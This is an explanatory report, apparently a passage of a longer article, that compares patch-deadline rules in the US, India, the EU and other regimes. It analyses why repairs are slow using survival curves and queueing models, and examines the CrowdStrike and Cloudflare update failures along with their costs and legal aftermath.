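The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT-In was "requiring" organisations to patch critical flaws within 12 hours where "feasible". Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* describes the 12 hours as "indicative", despite its headline. The timings are not yet part of any regulation, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, which discusses what they would require of organisations if they became part of one.

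CERT-In also accepts more kinds of response. An organisation can meet the 12-hour expectation by containing or mitigating the flaw, for example by isolating the affected machine, restricting who can reach it or filtering its traffic. Within 12 hours, a prepared team can disconnect a server far more easily than it can test a patch and install it across a company, but disconnecting the server stops the service.

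India's blueprint sets shorter deadlines than the United States does for both flaws above. An organisation following it would have had 12 hours instead of three days to fix NetScaler, and one day instead of 14 to fix libuser on an internal server. US agencies are legally required to meet their deadlines, but Indian companies so far have no legal duty to meet CERT-In's.

### How the rules compare

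The European Union places more emphasis on testing. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets security measures under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. The regulation covers cloud and data-centre companies, online marketplaces, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' computer systems) and similar digital businesses. These companies must install security patches within a reasonable time and test them before using them on live systems. They may decline a patch if its disadvantages outweigh its security benefits, but they must document their reasons.

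PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, gives companies that handle card data one month from release to install critical patches. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of a coming wave of patches, but its advice is not legally binding. Companies that want the British government's Cyber Essentials certificate must meet a separate 14-day rule.

| Rule | Time allowed | What counts as compliance | Testing and automatic updates | Penalty |
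|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 26-04 (US agencies) | 3, 14 or 60 days, or next upgrade | Patching by default; disabling or disconnecting the system | Requires automated reporting; hard cases go to CISA | No fines; CISA cannot compel agencies |
| CERT-In blueprint (India) | 12 hours to 5 days, as a guide | Patching, mitigation or containment | "Where feasible" leaves room for testing | None for missing the timings |
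| NCSC advice (UK) | No legal limit | Voluntary | General guidance is to update by default | None |
| PCI DSS (card payments) | One month for critical patches | Patching, then scanning again to confirm | Companies must test changes to live systems | Failed assessment; banks and card companies enforce it by contract |
| FedRAMP (US cloud suppliers) | CISA's timelines for KEV flaws | Patching, or mitigation that stops internet access or automated attacks | Valid technical reasons can excuse a missed timeline | Loss of certification |
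| NIS2 implementing regulation (EU) | "Reasonable time" | Patching, or a documented decision not to | Testing before live use | Fines; for the most important companies the maximum is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

None of these rules requires an organisation to install patches automatically. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, since it will require manufacturers to turn on automatic security updates by default in many products.

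The short deadlines make some automation hard to avoid, starting with the work that comes before a patch. To decide within two hours whether a new catalogue entry affects it, an agency needs software that already tracks which programs each machine runs and which machines outsiders can reach. Tenable, which sells software for this job, argues that human analysts alone can't keep answering four questions about thousands of flaws on thousands of machines. Its point is sound, especially since CISA publishes three of the four answers in bulk. The rules leave organisations more choice over whether a person tests and approves each patch. FedRAMP lets a provider mitigate first, and the EU regulation requires testing.

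### How the deadlines reach private companies

CISA's directive affects private companies most directly through FedRAMP. FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Because of the directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Cloud providers that aren't ready by then can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which they lose it.

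FedRAMP is also stricter than CISA on one of the four questions, because providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the providers have evidence otherwise. In CISA's table, that answer cuts the time to fix an exposed flaw that gives total control from 14 days to three, even if the flaw is not in the catalogue.

The directive will also affect agencies' other suppliers through their contracts, as Wiley Rein's lawyers expect contracting officers to start including its requirements. A supplier that misses a deadline may then have more to lose than the agency it serves, because the agency can drop it, while CISA has no power to fine the agency. In October 2026 the FBI removed an Accenture contractor over a breach that exposed the personal details of thousands of its employees, according to *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources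 say* (Winter and Satter, 2026). The news site Nextgov reported that a missed security patch had led to the breach.

Companies with no government customers face similar terms in private contracts. ComplianceHub.Wiki says large companies now routinely ask suppliers to fix any flaw in the KEV catalogue within a set number of days of its listing. It also says insurers ask about these repair times when a company applies for cover, and could use a missed deadline to dispute a claim.

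Insurers may later adopt the three-day limit. Rosanes (2026) writes in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* that CISA's timeline doesn't bind insurers but may become their benchmark. IANS Research expects parts of the directive to appear in policies. These are forecasts, and neither IANS Research nor ComplianceHub.Wiki names an insurer that has put the three-day limit in a policy.

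Other organisations may copy the deadlines. CISA encourages them to, and AFCEA, an association for people who work in military and government technology, quotes a CISA official recommending most of the agency's directives as best practice for everyone. Wiley Rein's lawyers call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warn that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow.

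Policies that copy CISA's deadlines can easily omit the distinctions that make its table manageable. ComplianceHub.Wiki offers a model policy that sets a 72-hour deadline for any catalogued flaw that is on an internet-facing machine or gives total control of any machine. The policy allows mitigation and temporary exceptions, but its deadline doesn't depend on whether an attack can be automated. A company that adopted it would have 72 hours to deal with the libuser flaw on an internal server, while CISA gives federal agencies 14 days.

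## Why short deadlines lead to automation

When CISA wrote its directive, organisations were taking far longer than three days to fix flaws that attackers were already using. Verizon's median time for a full fix was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. In October 2026 Moody's, a credit-rating agency, put the median for flaws in the KEV catalogue at 87 days, according to Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026).

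### How long repairs take

Verizon and Moody's measured different things. Verizon timed the full repair of each flaw, using data from more than 13,000 organisations. *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), from Moody's, uses internet scans by its affiliate Bitsight, which look for vulnerable machines at about 9,500 organisations that Moody's rates. It times each flaw from the first scan that found it until scans stopped finding it. These scans can detect only about 35% of the flaws in the catalogue. They may also find servers that a company has forgotten and never recorded, which could be one reason why Moody's figure is higher.

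Qualys, which supplied much of Verizon's patching data, gives a third median of only nine days from detection to repair (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). This is probably because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon counts a fix as complete only when the last machine is patched. If a company patches 80 of its 100 laptops within a week and the other 20 after six weeks, the median laptop is patched within a week, but the full fix takes six.

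A survival curve shows the share of affected machines still unpatched on each day, which avoids having to choose between these medians. Across more than 10,000 organisations in 2025, 85% of machines with a critical flaw were still unpatched on the day CISA added it to its catalogue, according to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. A week later it was 63%, after three weeks 33% and after 90 days 12%. Organisations therefore patched only about a quarter of the remaining machines in the first week. Most of them had no duty to move faster, so the curve shows how quickly they usually patch rather than the fastest they could manage.

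Verizon's analysts suggested that the data might reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that waits for human decisions. Qualys, which sells automated patching, goes further and argues that no extra staff, tools or process can close the gap. Its own figures only partly support the claim. The share of affected machines still vulnerable 28 days after listing fell from about 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025, which is more variation than a fixed limit would produce. The first week, which is the one that matters for a three-day deadline, looks more like a limit, since the share of critical flaws still open after seven days went from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025.

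The volume of work grew too. Qualys counted 527 million instances of catalogued flaws on machines in 2025, up from 69 million in 2022, though part of that increase came from covering more organisations. Verizon found a more modest rise for the typical organisation, from a median of 11 catalogued flaws to patch in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

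Verizon attributes the slower repairs to this growth. AI had little to do with it, because Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. The Moody's figure also predates the October report, which used scans from February 2026. Moody's had already published the same median in March.

Repair speed may not be the best measure. Moody's found no clear relationship between how quickly a sector typically repairs flaws and how many of its members suffer breaches, but sectors where more organisations had left a catalogued flaw open for 45 days or longer had more breaches. This is only a correlation, and organisations with many internet-facing systems probably have more long-open flaws and more breaches. Still, an attacker needs only one way in, so a company that patches most machines in a day and forgets one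 server may gain less than its average suggests.

### Why administrators delay patches

There is little research on why patching is delayed, and most of it predates the AI debate. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined 132 delayed tasks that eight teams at two healthcare organisations recorded between October 2016 and May 2021. It traced the delays to technical, human and organisational causes. *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources* (2020), an interview study of system administrators, identified only one earlier study that had systematically examined how they handle updates.

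Some of the delay comes from the equipment. In factories, updates need long testing, must wait for maintenance windows and can stop production. Older machines may have no patch at all. Moody's found that 85% of rated non-financial companies in Japan had a catalogued flaw visible for at least 45 days, compared with 41% of Japanese financial institutions. It thinks the companies' old systems and the stricter supervision of finance explain the gap.

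False alarms also take up time. In January 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws. The share of reports that led to a confirmed flaw had fallen from about 15% to about 5% as large numbers of low-quality AI-generated reports came in, according to Moody's *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026).

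Automation can remove some of these delays. Software can find machines, rank flaws and issue a standard approval overnight, but it cannot make a factory stop its production line early or produce a patch for a machine whose maker no longer supports it.

### A three-day repair, hour by hour

The example below shows where the time might go. The hours are invented, and each step starts when the previous one ends.

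| Step | Mostly by hand | Ranking automated, approval given in advance | Inventory automated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find affected machines | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Rank the flaw | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Test the patch | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Approve it | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy it | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Check the result | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Total hours** | **104** | **73** | **62** |

A company that does most of this by hand needs 104 hours, but a three-day deadline allows 72. Even if software ranks the flaw in an hour and managers approve this kind of update in advance, the total is 73 hours. Staff then have to make up for any setback, such as a failed installation, by shortening another step. Testing is the easiest to cut because staff can decide when they have tested enough, while the time needed to install and check the patch depends on the machines.

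In the last column, the company has an up-to-date inventory, finishes in 62 hours and still tests for a full day. On these numbers, three days is tight but leaves time for testing.

Deployment alone takes the company 24 hours, so it could meet the 12-hour expectation in India's blueprint only by containing the flaw first. Following CISA's advice to patch the most dangerous flaws within about a day would leave no time for testing.

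The example also assumes that people work through the night. Staff who work only on weekdays would have roughly one working day to deal with a flaw that CISA lists on a Friday evening. Some flaws require staff to check whether attackers have already broken in, and the table leaves out that step.

### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

A repair that takes less than three days can still miss a three-day deadline because staff are busy with other repairs. In 2026, several groups of researchers described this problem with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. New flaws are like customers joining a queue, and the people who patch them are like servers at a counter. If flaws arrive faster than staff can repair them, the backlog keeps growing.

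Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) tested the idea in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, using records from open-source projects and security tickets from a global logistics company. From only the dates when flaws appeared and were closed, they estimated the number of people working on them with 91 to 96% accuracy. So treating patching as limited by staff capacity seems reasonable, at least in those settings.

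Repair times grow well before flaws arrive faster than a team can fix them. In the simplest model, the average time a flaw stays open, including the repair itself, is one divided by the difference between the team's capacity and the arrival rate. If a team can repair 12 flaws a week and 10 arrive, the average flaw is open for half a week. With 11 arrivals it is open for a week, and with 11.5 for two weeks. The delay grows even though the team works as fast as before and repairs more flaws. Verizon's longer median could have the same cause.

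AI can speed up attackers and defenders alike. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, calculated what happens in a simple model, with these results per unit of time:

| Scenario | New flaws | Patching capacity | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI speeds up everything fourfold | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI speeds up new flaws and attacks only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

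When everything speeds up fourfold, the backlog stays the same length and attackers still exploit about 41% of new flaws. But four times as many flaws arrive each month, so there are four times as many successful attacks. If everything except the defenders speeds up, attackers exploit about 66% of new flaws.

The absolute numbers are unreliable. In this model every flaw ends in either a patch or an exploit, so if five arrive and staff can patch at most 2.5, attackers should exploit at least 2.5 in the long run, not 2.06. The fourfold increase doesn't depend on that error, because multiplying every rate by four makes the same events happen four times as fast.

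Yun and colleagues also assume that all flaws are equally serious, that attacks increase in proportion to the backlog, and that a flaw leaves the queue once someone exploits it. They treat arrivals and repairs as memoryless, meaning that how long a flaw has already waited does not help predict how much longer it will wait. But in their own data on 4,410 flaws from 260 open-source projects, very long delays were much more common than a memoryless model predicts.

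*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who draw in other attackers, so the longer a flaw stays open, the more people exploit it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the patching capacity they have left after dealing with new flaws.

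Cosandal and colleagues start with a case in which the crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and spare patching capacity is 0.20. Each flaw attracts 34 exploits on average. They then doubled the rate at which attackers arrive, the rate at which defenders discover flaws, and total patching capacity. The crowd's growth rate jumped to 0.55 and spare capacity to 1.20, but the discovery rate rose only to 0.50. The average number of exploits per flaw then had no upper bound, because a few flaws that defenders discover very late collect so many exploits.

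That result assumes that AI doesn't change how quickly new flaws appear or how quickly each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on. Cosandal and colleagues kept these two rates fixed to isolate other effects. If attackers also move on twice as fast, the paper's formula gives an average of about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. In a variant where attackers lose interest over time, the average is always finite. So equal AI progress on both sides guarantees neither that defenders stay as safe as before nor that they fall behind.

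For a company that installs other people's patches, discovery mostly means learning that one of its machines has the flaw. A faster patching tool won't help much if discovery is the slow part. Cosandal and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the number of exploits is lowest when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity.

Spare capacity also matters in the simpler model. With 100 new flaws per unit of time, Yun and colleagues found 6.79 successful exploits when patching capacity equalled arrivals and 0.29 when it was double. A deadline moves some flaws to the front of the queue but does not itself add capacity, so the others wait longer unless the organisation drops some work or finds a faster way to do it.

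### What organisations automate first

Erik Nost, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said in June 2026 that most large companies were not yet using autonomous remediation, according to TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*. He advises companies to start by automating the ranking of flaws, the sequence of steps in a repair, and the check that a patch worked.

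Automating the inventory of machines removes less human judgement than automating other steps. CISA's directive pushes agencies to do this by requiring them to continuously label every machine that outsiders can reach with its owner, type, environment and exposure. Agencies that don't report automatically must send CISA an update every seven days, according to Forward Networks' *Responding to CISA Binding Operational Directive 26-04*. The risk is that people stop looking for machines the software can't detect. A wrong label can also give a public server a 60-day deadline, and no one may notice.

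Ranking is easy to automate because CISA supplies most of the answers, but an automatic ranking is only as accurate as those answers. A program would have given the NetScaler flaw the long deadline until watchTowr corrected the supplier's description. An experienced administrator might have been suspicious of any memory flaw in an internet-facing device, though a busy one might not have been.

Managers usually automate approval by agreeing in advance that a certain kind of update can go ahead. This removes the longest wait in the example above, but it also removes the chance for someone to object to a particular update, for example because payroll runs that night. The company can recover some of that protection by writing exceptions into the rules, but only for conflicts it has anticipated.

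Organisations tend to start automatic patching on their least important machines. Nost says that most organisations that patch automatically do so for less critical or easy cases. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) recommends automating patches for laptops and other staff devices, and saving people's time for production systems, the ones that run the business. When rollout is automatic, organisations give up a person's judgement about whether the first patched machines are healthy enough for the rollout to continue.

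CISA's three-day deadlines fall mostly on machines that face the internet, which are often the production systems that companies least want to patch without supervision. Automating laptop patching helps meet those deadlines only indirectly, by freeing time for the people who look after the servers.

Temporary blocking rules can be the fastest option, since a firewall supplier can protect thousands of customers with one rule within hours. But the rules leave the flaw in place and make customers depend on the supplier's testing, as they did with Cloudflare's React protection.

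### Whether the deadlines force anyone to automate

Short deadlines don't force most organisations to automate. CISA expects its directive to save work overall, since only 1% of the flaws at the agency it analysed needed a three-day repair and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that this should free up time for the most urgent patches, according to CyberScoop. CISA is reducing the amount of incoming work instead of requiring agencies to handle more.

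The figures come from a single agency and, as Tenable explains, count each flaw on each machine separately. At those rates, an agency with 100,000 open cases would have 1,000 urgent ones and 60,000 that can wait. If the urgent cases are all one browser flaw on similar laptops, a patching tool can fix them in a single job, but if they are 1,000 different flaws on old servers, they could keep a team busy for months.

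A snapshot also can't show how often urgent flaws arrive. CISA added an average of 20 flaws a month to the catalogue in 2025, according to Moody's. An agency that used every affected product and had three days to fix each flaw would have about two repairs under way at any time, and many agencies would have fewer. The typical organisation in Verizon's data had 16 catalogued flaws to patch in a year, or about one every three weeks. A well-prepared team could handle that many emergencies without much automation if the flaws were not spread across too many machines.

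Tod Beardsley, the catalogue's former head, is more pessimistic. He wrote that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up a three-day pace today. Butera said CISA had discussed the timelines with a few agencies beforehand. Neither has results to cite yet.

Organisations can also respond by patching before CISA lists a flaw. Abbasi describes a minority that use threat information to identify the flaws attackers are likely to use, and start repairing them days or weeks early. This requires better ranking of flaws, but not necessarily a machine that patches without approval. The number of these early repairs rose by 30% in 2025, but their share of the total fell because the number of cases grew faster.

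Where the rules allow, an organisation can also mitigate the flaw, seek an exception or disconnect the machine. Disconnecting may be fine for a little-used website but impossible for a hospital's patient records system.

An agency can also miss the deadline. CISA can do little to punish it for this, so the agency may decide that a late patch is safer than an untested one.

The pressure to automate is strongest on companies that would lose business by being late, especially cloud suppliers, which can lose their FedRAMP certification. The option to mitigate a vulnerability before patching it doesn't remove that pressure, because a supplier with thousands of servers will probably automate its blocking rules too. Configuring each server by hand could take as long as patching it.

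## When an automatic update is faulty

A supplier that automatically protects thousands of customers can break many of their systems at once with a faulty update. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out one faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare took down a large share of the websites it serves while trying to protect them from the React flaw. Both companies published detailed accounts, so these failures are easier to study than most. But they were also much worse than most, so we can learn little from them about how often updates go wrong.

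### The file that crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on each customer's machine to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike installs each new version of the sensor on its own machines first, then gives it to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also updates the sensor with Rapid Response Content, data files that tell the sensor what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), those files went out without a staged rollout, and the settings that let customers delay new sensor versions did not apply to them.

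In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, which programs on a Windows machine use to pass data to each other. The fault was that the feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information for a detection rule to examine, but the sensor supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to look there.

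On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st position of a list. The list had only 20 items, so the sensor read memory beyond its end. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error like this crashes the whole machine instead of one program.

Several checks should have caught the miscount:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
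|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the two counts |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases accepted anything in the 21st position |
| Stress test, March 2024 | The test rule also accepted anything |
| Validator that examined each new file | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items |
| The sensor, while running | It did not check the length of the list before reading |
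| Four earlier rules sent to customers | None of them used the 21st position |

Most of these checks had the same blind spot, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. CrowdStrike relied on the stress test, the validator and the four earlier successes when it released the new rules. Loading the new file on one Windows machine with a working sensor would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because affected machines crashed the next time Windows reported activity of this type.

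CrowdStrike describes the file as part of its regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. Attackers had not forced the company to hurry, but it also used the fast delivery system it had built for emergencies for routine work, so a file that could have waited a day reached customers as quickly as an urgent one.

### Repair by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Machines that were switched off or offline for those 78 minutes were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those affected ran critical services.

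Withdrawing the file did not help most machines that had already crashed, because the sensor loads early when Windows starts and they crashed again before they could download a correction. According to GeekWire, someone had to start each one in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file. Many rollback plans depend on a broken machine still being able to start and connect to the network, which these machines could not do. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

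CrowdStrike fixed the miscount and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began testing every new rule. New files now go to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, with a pause after each step to collect data. Customers can choose when and where to accept them. A customer that waits is less likely to receive a bad file but gets new detections later.

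In November 2024 Microsoft announced quick machine recovery, which lets a Windows machine that cannot start fetch a repair over the internet. In June 2025 it said that security companies in its partner programme would have to send updates in stages and monitor the results. It also promised some of them a way to build products that run outside the kernel, where a similar fault should crash only the security product.

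### Cloudflare's attempt to block the React attacks

Cloudflare's failure is a closer example of the problem of short deadlines, because attackers were already exploiting the flaw that Cloudflare was trying to protect against. Its firewall holds part of each web request in memory for inspection, and until 5 December 2025 it held at most 128 kilobytes. Next.js, one of the toolkits that contained the faulty React code, accepts requests of up to one megabyte by default. An attack placed late in a large request might have escaped inspection, so Cloudflare decided to raise its limit to one megabyte.

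Cloudflare (2025) sent out the larger limit gradually, as it does with software. During the rollout, staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit. Customers did not depend on the tool, so staff switched it off, using a separate settings system that reaches every Cloudflare server within seconds.

Switching off the tool exposed a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older server software for years. The software skipped the tool's test rules, as instructed, but then tried to process their results, which didn't exist, and returned an error page in place of the website. The failure affected every customer that was still on the older software and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carried.

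The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached Cloudflare's whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, by which time the fault had affected every part of the network. They had restored all traffic by 09:12.

Cloudflare staff followed a written procedure that they had used several times before, though never on this type of rule, and the company did not find that anyone had skipped a step to save time. They rolled out the change that looked risky in stages but sent the one that looked harmless everywhere at once. Staff working against a deadline will probably make many small supporting changes like this one, and each can do serious damage if it isn't rolled out in stages.

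Cloudflare already knew that the channel was dangerous. On 18 November, a change to a database's permissions had set off a failure across its network that lasted about two hours and ten minutes (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Cloudflare planned to roll out such changes in stages but had not finished the work when the React flaw became public.

Cloudflare finished this work in spring 2026. The company says most configuration changes now go out in steps, and a system called Snapstone watches for errors and automatically reverses bad changes. If a server receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good one, some services will let traffic through without the check. That avoids an outage, but if the check is for security, attacks may get through while the website appears to work normally.

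Cloudflare also updates some services for customers on free plans first and for the most critical customers last. This order makes sense for ordinary software, but if an update protects against an attack already under way, the customers with the most to lose would wait longest for it.

On 22 January 2026, while this work was going on, an error in an automated routing policy caused a router in Miami to leak routes, Cloudflare reported. Routes are the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic. This was not a security update, but it was the same kind of failure, in which an automated change to settings did something its operators had not intended.

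### How often patches are faulty

Neither CrowdStrike nor Cloudflare says in these accounts how many similar updates went out without trouble, so the accounts can't be used to calculate a failure rate. CrowdStrike's four earlier successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if one release in four were faulty, four in a row would succeed about 32% of the time.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), by Frank Li and Vern Paxson, examined more than 4,000 ordinary fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Nearly 5% harmed the software in some way, and 7% did not completely fix the vulnerability.

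Zuoning Yin and colleagues reported higher rates in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), which sampled fixes for faults found after release in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. The two studies do not contradict each other, because most of the sampled fixes were not security fixes and all came from large, complicated systems.

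These percentages count faulty fixes rather than broken machines, so a fix that disrupts one rarely used feature counts the same as one that stops every machine from starting. Developers may also correct some bad fixes before customers receive them. Both studies are old and describe code that people wrote, so they don't measure errors in AI-written fixes.

Still, the rates give a rough idea of what to expect. The typical organisation in Verizon's data had 16 catalogued flaws to patch in 2025. At Li and Paxson's rates, roughly one of those patches would do some harm and one would leave the flaw partly open. An agency that used every product in CISA's catalogue would install about 240 such patches a year, of which about 12 would do harm and 17 would leave the flaw partly open. Most of the harm would probably be minor.

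A company that installs an incomplete patch by the deadline has complied with the rule but is still vulnerable. It won't notice this by watching its machines, because they work normally. One of React's December 2025 fixes was incomplete.

### What a staged rollout can detect

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and then stopped, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

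The first group is more likely to reveal a fault if the group is larger or the fault is more common. If an update breaks each machine with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a group of *n* machines is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an update that breaks one machine in 1,000, that chance is about 39% in a group of 500 and about 95% in a group of 3,000.

| The update breaks | Group of 100 | Group of 500 | Group of 3,000 |
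|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine in 100 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 machine in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 machine in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, a fault that affects one in N machines has a 95% chance of showing up in a group of about 3N machines. A fault that breaks every machine, like CrowdStrike's, would show up on a single machine.

A company with 5,000 machines can't reliably detect a one-in-1,000 fault with a first group of 500, but it loses little by missing one, because the update breaks only about five machines. For a supplier with 8.5 million machines, the same fault breaks about 8,500. The supplier can easily assemble a first group of 3,000, which is less than 0.04% of its machines. So suppliers have the most to gain from staging updates and are best placed to do it, while a small customer benefits mostly from the stages its supplier has already run.

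The arithmetic is optimistic in several ways. It counts a fault as detected as soon as one machine fails, but machines also fail for other reasons. Suppose one machine in 500 crashes on an ordinary day. A group of 3,000 would have about six crashes without any update, and a fault affecting one machine in 1,000 would add three. Nine or more crashes would happen by chance on about 15% of ordinary days, so someone monitoring the rollout might reasonably let it continue. Monitoring has to track something more specific than total crashes, such as crashes inside the updated program.

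Faults that appear slowly are even harder to catch. Suppose the one-in-1,000 fault takes an average of 48 hours to appear, at random times. Only about 8% of the eventual failures would appear in the first four hours, and the chance that the fault would show up in a group of 3,000 in that time would fall from 95% to about 21%.

The formula also holds only if the first group resembles the rest. Volunteers and technical staff are convenient first groups, but their machines tend to be newer and seldom run payroll software. A small group that includes one machine of each important type tests an update better than a large group of identical laptops.

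### Fitting the stages into three days

In the earlier worked example, a company with an automated inventory repaired a flaw in 62 hours, ten hours inside a three-day deadline. Suppose it adds a four-hour stage on a first group and a twelve-hour stage on a larger one. The repair would then take 78 hours and miss the deadline by six hours.

The company could run the stages during its 24-hour test on spare machines. It would then meet the deadline, but a few working machines would receive a patch that staff had not finished testing. It could instead count the first stage as part of the test and spend less time testing on spare machines, but it might then miss faults that don't appear in the first group. In the same example, the company that still found its machines by hand took 73 hours without any stages, so it would have to cut something to fit in even a short stage.

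Severe, immediate faults take less time to catch. Cloudflare's alerts fired within three minutes, and CrowdStrike's file crashed machines soon after they received it. A half-hour stage in each rollout would probably have caught both faults, and even India's 12-hour expectation leaves room for that. Short deadlines therefore still leave time to prevent failures like these, but they are more of a problem for the slower testing that finds rare and delayed faults.

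Staging also leaves the last group of machines vulnerable until their turn comes. A company can reduce this risk by updating internet-facing machines early or by mitigating the flaw on machines that have to wait. But updating exposed servers first makes the most important machines the test group. Whether a delay is worth the extra exposure depends on how likely an attack is in those hours.

### Who pays

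The most widely quoted estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike failure is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix, a company that monitors and insures cloud services (*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion*, 2024). It covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The breakdown in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* includes $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel.

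Parametrix also gives an average loss of $44 million per company. Across 500 companies, that would be $22 billion, so the average must cover only the roughly 120 companies that the failure hit. The total leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and companies abroad, and Parametrix published it only five days after the failure, when Delta Air Lines was just recovering. Delta later put its cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to 2LT International News. That is more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all the airlines, so the airline estimate is probably too low.

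Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of the losses it counted, because large companies bear the first part of any loss and their policies have low limits. CIO Dive reported that CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, potentially the worst loss for cyber insurance in 20 years. Gorelick (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

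United Airlines was better insured than most and still paid a large share of its loss. It puts its covered loss at $113.7 million and had to bear the first $50 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Seven insurers paid their full limits. An eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million, and United sued it in July 2026. The dispute is over $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels, refunds and other help for stranded passengers, which it says federal rules required. According to Romero's *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (2026), Homesite has asked a court to rule that it owes nothing and says United would be recovering some of its losses twice.

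CrowdStrike has paid far less than its customers lost. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, from the annual report it filed in March 2026, records $177.8 million in expenses from the failure over two financial years, after insurance, or about 3% of Parametrix's estimate. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says its insurers will cover them entirely. It also gave customers what it calls commitment packages. The Justice Department and the financial regulator had asked it for information about the failure and related matters.

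People with no direct contract with CrowdStrike have gained the least from legal action. A federal court in Texas dismissed a claim by airline passengers against the company in June 2025, and their appeal was still pending in March 2026. In January 2026 the court also dismissed a claim by investors who said the company had misled them, and they did not appeal.

Delta's lawsuit is the main test of whether a customer can recover more. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, compared with just over 1,600 at United, and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. It says CrowdStrike sent out the update without adequate testing, a staged rollout or Delta's consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of their help. If they are right, Delta caused much of its own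 loss, even though CrowdStrike caused the crash.

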